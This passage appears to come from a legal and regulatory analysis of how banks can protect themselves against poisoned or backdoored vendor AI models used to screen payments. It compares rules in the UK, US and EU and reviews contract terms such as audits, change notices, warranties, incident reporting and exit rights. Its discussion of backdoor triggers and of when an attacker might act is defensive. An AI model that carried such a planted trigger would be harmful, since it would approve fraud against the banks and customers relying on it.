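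The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has had principles for model risk in force since May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. These banks should satisfy themselves that vendors' models have been validated to the same standard as their own, but the principles give them no new power over a vendor that refuses to cooperate.

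| Document | Binding? | Generative AI | Names poisoning? | Gives the bank access to training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance, April 2026 | No | Excluded | No | No, but expects banks to understand it |
| OCC examiner framework, November 2026 | No | Main focus | Yes | No |
| Proposed US guidance on suppliers | No, and not final | Not specific to AI | Not specific to AI | No, and a bank may accept a refusal |
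| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for credit scoring from December 2027 | Covered if the use is high-risk | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, training summary | Yes | Covered | No | Only a public summary |
| DORA | Yes | Covered as part of a technology service | No | Possibly, through audit rights |
| UK model risk principles | No, but supervisors expect compliance | Not excluded | No | No |

### What each contract term can secure

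A bank has to negotiate for any access the law doesn't give it. Ballard Spahr's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For Banks' Use Of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that ordinary service agreements and security reviews may not adequately cover third-party AI. The National Law Review suggests an AI addendum that covers audits, model changes, incidents, liability and the vendor's own AI suppliers. These are lawyers' suggestions, not OCC requirements, and some would help much more than others against a backdoor.

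Audit rights are the most direct way to get access to the data. A clause that mentions only "security controls" might let an auditor check passwords and firewalls but not training labels. The clause should name the training records, their change history and the weights of each released version, and require the vendor to keep them, because an auditor cannot inspect deleted records. If the vendor objects to disclosure, the parties could agree on a confidential audit. The auditor can still miss poisoned records, and the vendor cannot grant rights it lacks over a base model developer's data.

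The bank can use **notice of model changes** to decide when to test again. Steptoe points out that validating a model once may not be enough if the vendor later modifies it. The contract should require notice of all changes to the weights, not only "material" ones, because a vendor might not consider routine retraining material.

Notice is much more useful if the bank can also keep the previous version running for a while. If an attacker poisoned only the latest training data, the old version would still recognise the fraud that the new one had learned to approve. The bank could hold payments that the old version scored as fraud and the new one scored as safe, which could stop the first fraudulent payment. If the versions disagreed like this on 0.02% of a million daily payments, staff would have 200 to review. But the comparison would miss a backdoor present in both versions, and an attacker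 could wait until the bank had switched off the old one.

**Warranties on data sources** should describe facts that somebody can check. Mayer Brown gives similar advice about the limits on what an AI agent may do. A vendor cannot honestly guarantee that its model contains no backdoor, because no practical test could show this. It could guarantee that every payment record came from a named client bank, that nobody had changed the labels without recording it, and that the base model matched a stated hash. The vendor would then be in breach if an employee invented 500 records, but not if the data included a fraud ring's undisputed payments.

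Vendors often warrant facts only "to the best of their knowledge". With that wording, the employee's false records might not breach the warranty if no manager knew about them. The bank should try to remove the phrase from warranties about facts the vendor can control.

**Incident reporting** usually depends on how the contract defines an incident. Many contracts focus on stolen customer data or service outages, and poisoning may involve neither. The definition should include unexplained changes to training records or weights, and news that a component contains malicious code or a backdoor. Mayer Brown suggests parties could limit the remedies for minor breaches while requiring the vendor to report every action an agent takes outside its authority. A similar arrangement would suit training data, since a change to a few hundred labels might look too small to justify a claim.

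A vendor cannot report tampering it has not discovered, but it can pass one client's discovery on to the others. Suppose a vendor supplies the same model to 40 banks, and one of them finds the trigger after a loss. If all 40 contracts require prompt notice, the other 39 banks can block the trigger before they lose money. Without this requirement, the vendor might prefer to fix the model quietly in its next update.

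**Indemnity** means the vendor compensates the bank for certain losses. It doesn't help find a backdoor, but it gives the vendor a reason to guard its data. For example, a vendor might charge $300,000 a year and cap its liability at one year's fees. If a criminal group used a backdoor to obtain $1 million in loans, the bank could recover at most 30% of the money. With only a one in ten chance of proving that tampering caused the loss, its expected recovery would be $30,000. A higher cap would help, and so would a term requiring the vendor to pay if it failed to keep the records needed to investigate.

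**Exit terms** limit the damage once the bank suspects tampering. The bank should be able to suspend the model immediately, without proving that it contains a backdoor, because an investigation could take months. It also needs another way to screen payments in the meantime. The contract could require the vendor to deposit a copy of each version with an independent custodian, so that neither party could destroy the evidence once a dispute begins. Before moving to a rival vendor, the bank should ask which base model that vendor uses, in case it is the same one.

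A bank that downloads an open-weight model usually gets none of these terms, because open licences typically exclude any warranty. The bank has to either go without them or buy the model through a company that offers them.

### Banks that cannot bargain

A small bank may be unable to demand these terms. If a vendor has 400 similar clients, each provides 0.25% of its revenue, and the vendor may prefer losing one client to opening its training data to all of them. US regulators have recognised the wider problem. In late 2025, the OCC asked community banks about the challenges they faced in dealing with essential suppliers, according to Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report* (2025). The proposed guidance on suppliers came with a statement on how community banks deal with their core service providers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk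 management guidance* (2026).

Small banks could manage supplier risk together through consortia, which the proposed guidance would recognise. A group has more bargaining power than any of its members, and it can share expenses. If 200 banks split the cost of a $400,000 audit of a vendor's training data, each would pay $2,000. But they would all depend on the same auditor, so a poisoned dataset that the auditor missed would reach every member.

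Certification would require even less of each bank. In October 2025, the American Bankers Association asked policymakers to encourage voluntary standards and certification in the AI supply chain, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025). A certificate could confirm that a vendor restricts who can edit labels, keeps its training data and signs each release. Vendors might meet such a standard to win business, even if no single client could force them to. But a vendor that can choose its certifier may choose a lenient one, and a yearly certificate is weak evidence about a model that is retrained every week.

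Supervisors could also examine suppliers directly. Under DORA, European authorities oversee technology providers that they designate as critical to the financial sector, and the UK has a similar regime. In the US, the Bank Service Company Act lets federal bank regulators examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks. Direct examination is the best answer to the bargaining problem because supervisors do not need a contract or a large account to use these powers.

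The European and UK regimes are likely to leave out many vendors because they concentrate on suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system. A fraud vendor with 30 small clients may never qualify. The developer of the vendor's base model may be even harder for supervisors to reach, particularly if it has no contract with any bank or operates in another country. Supervisors could start by asking banks and vendors to name the base model behind each important product. The answers would show where one examination could protect the most banks.
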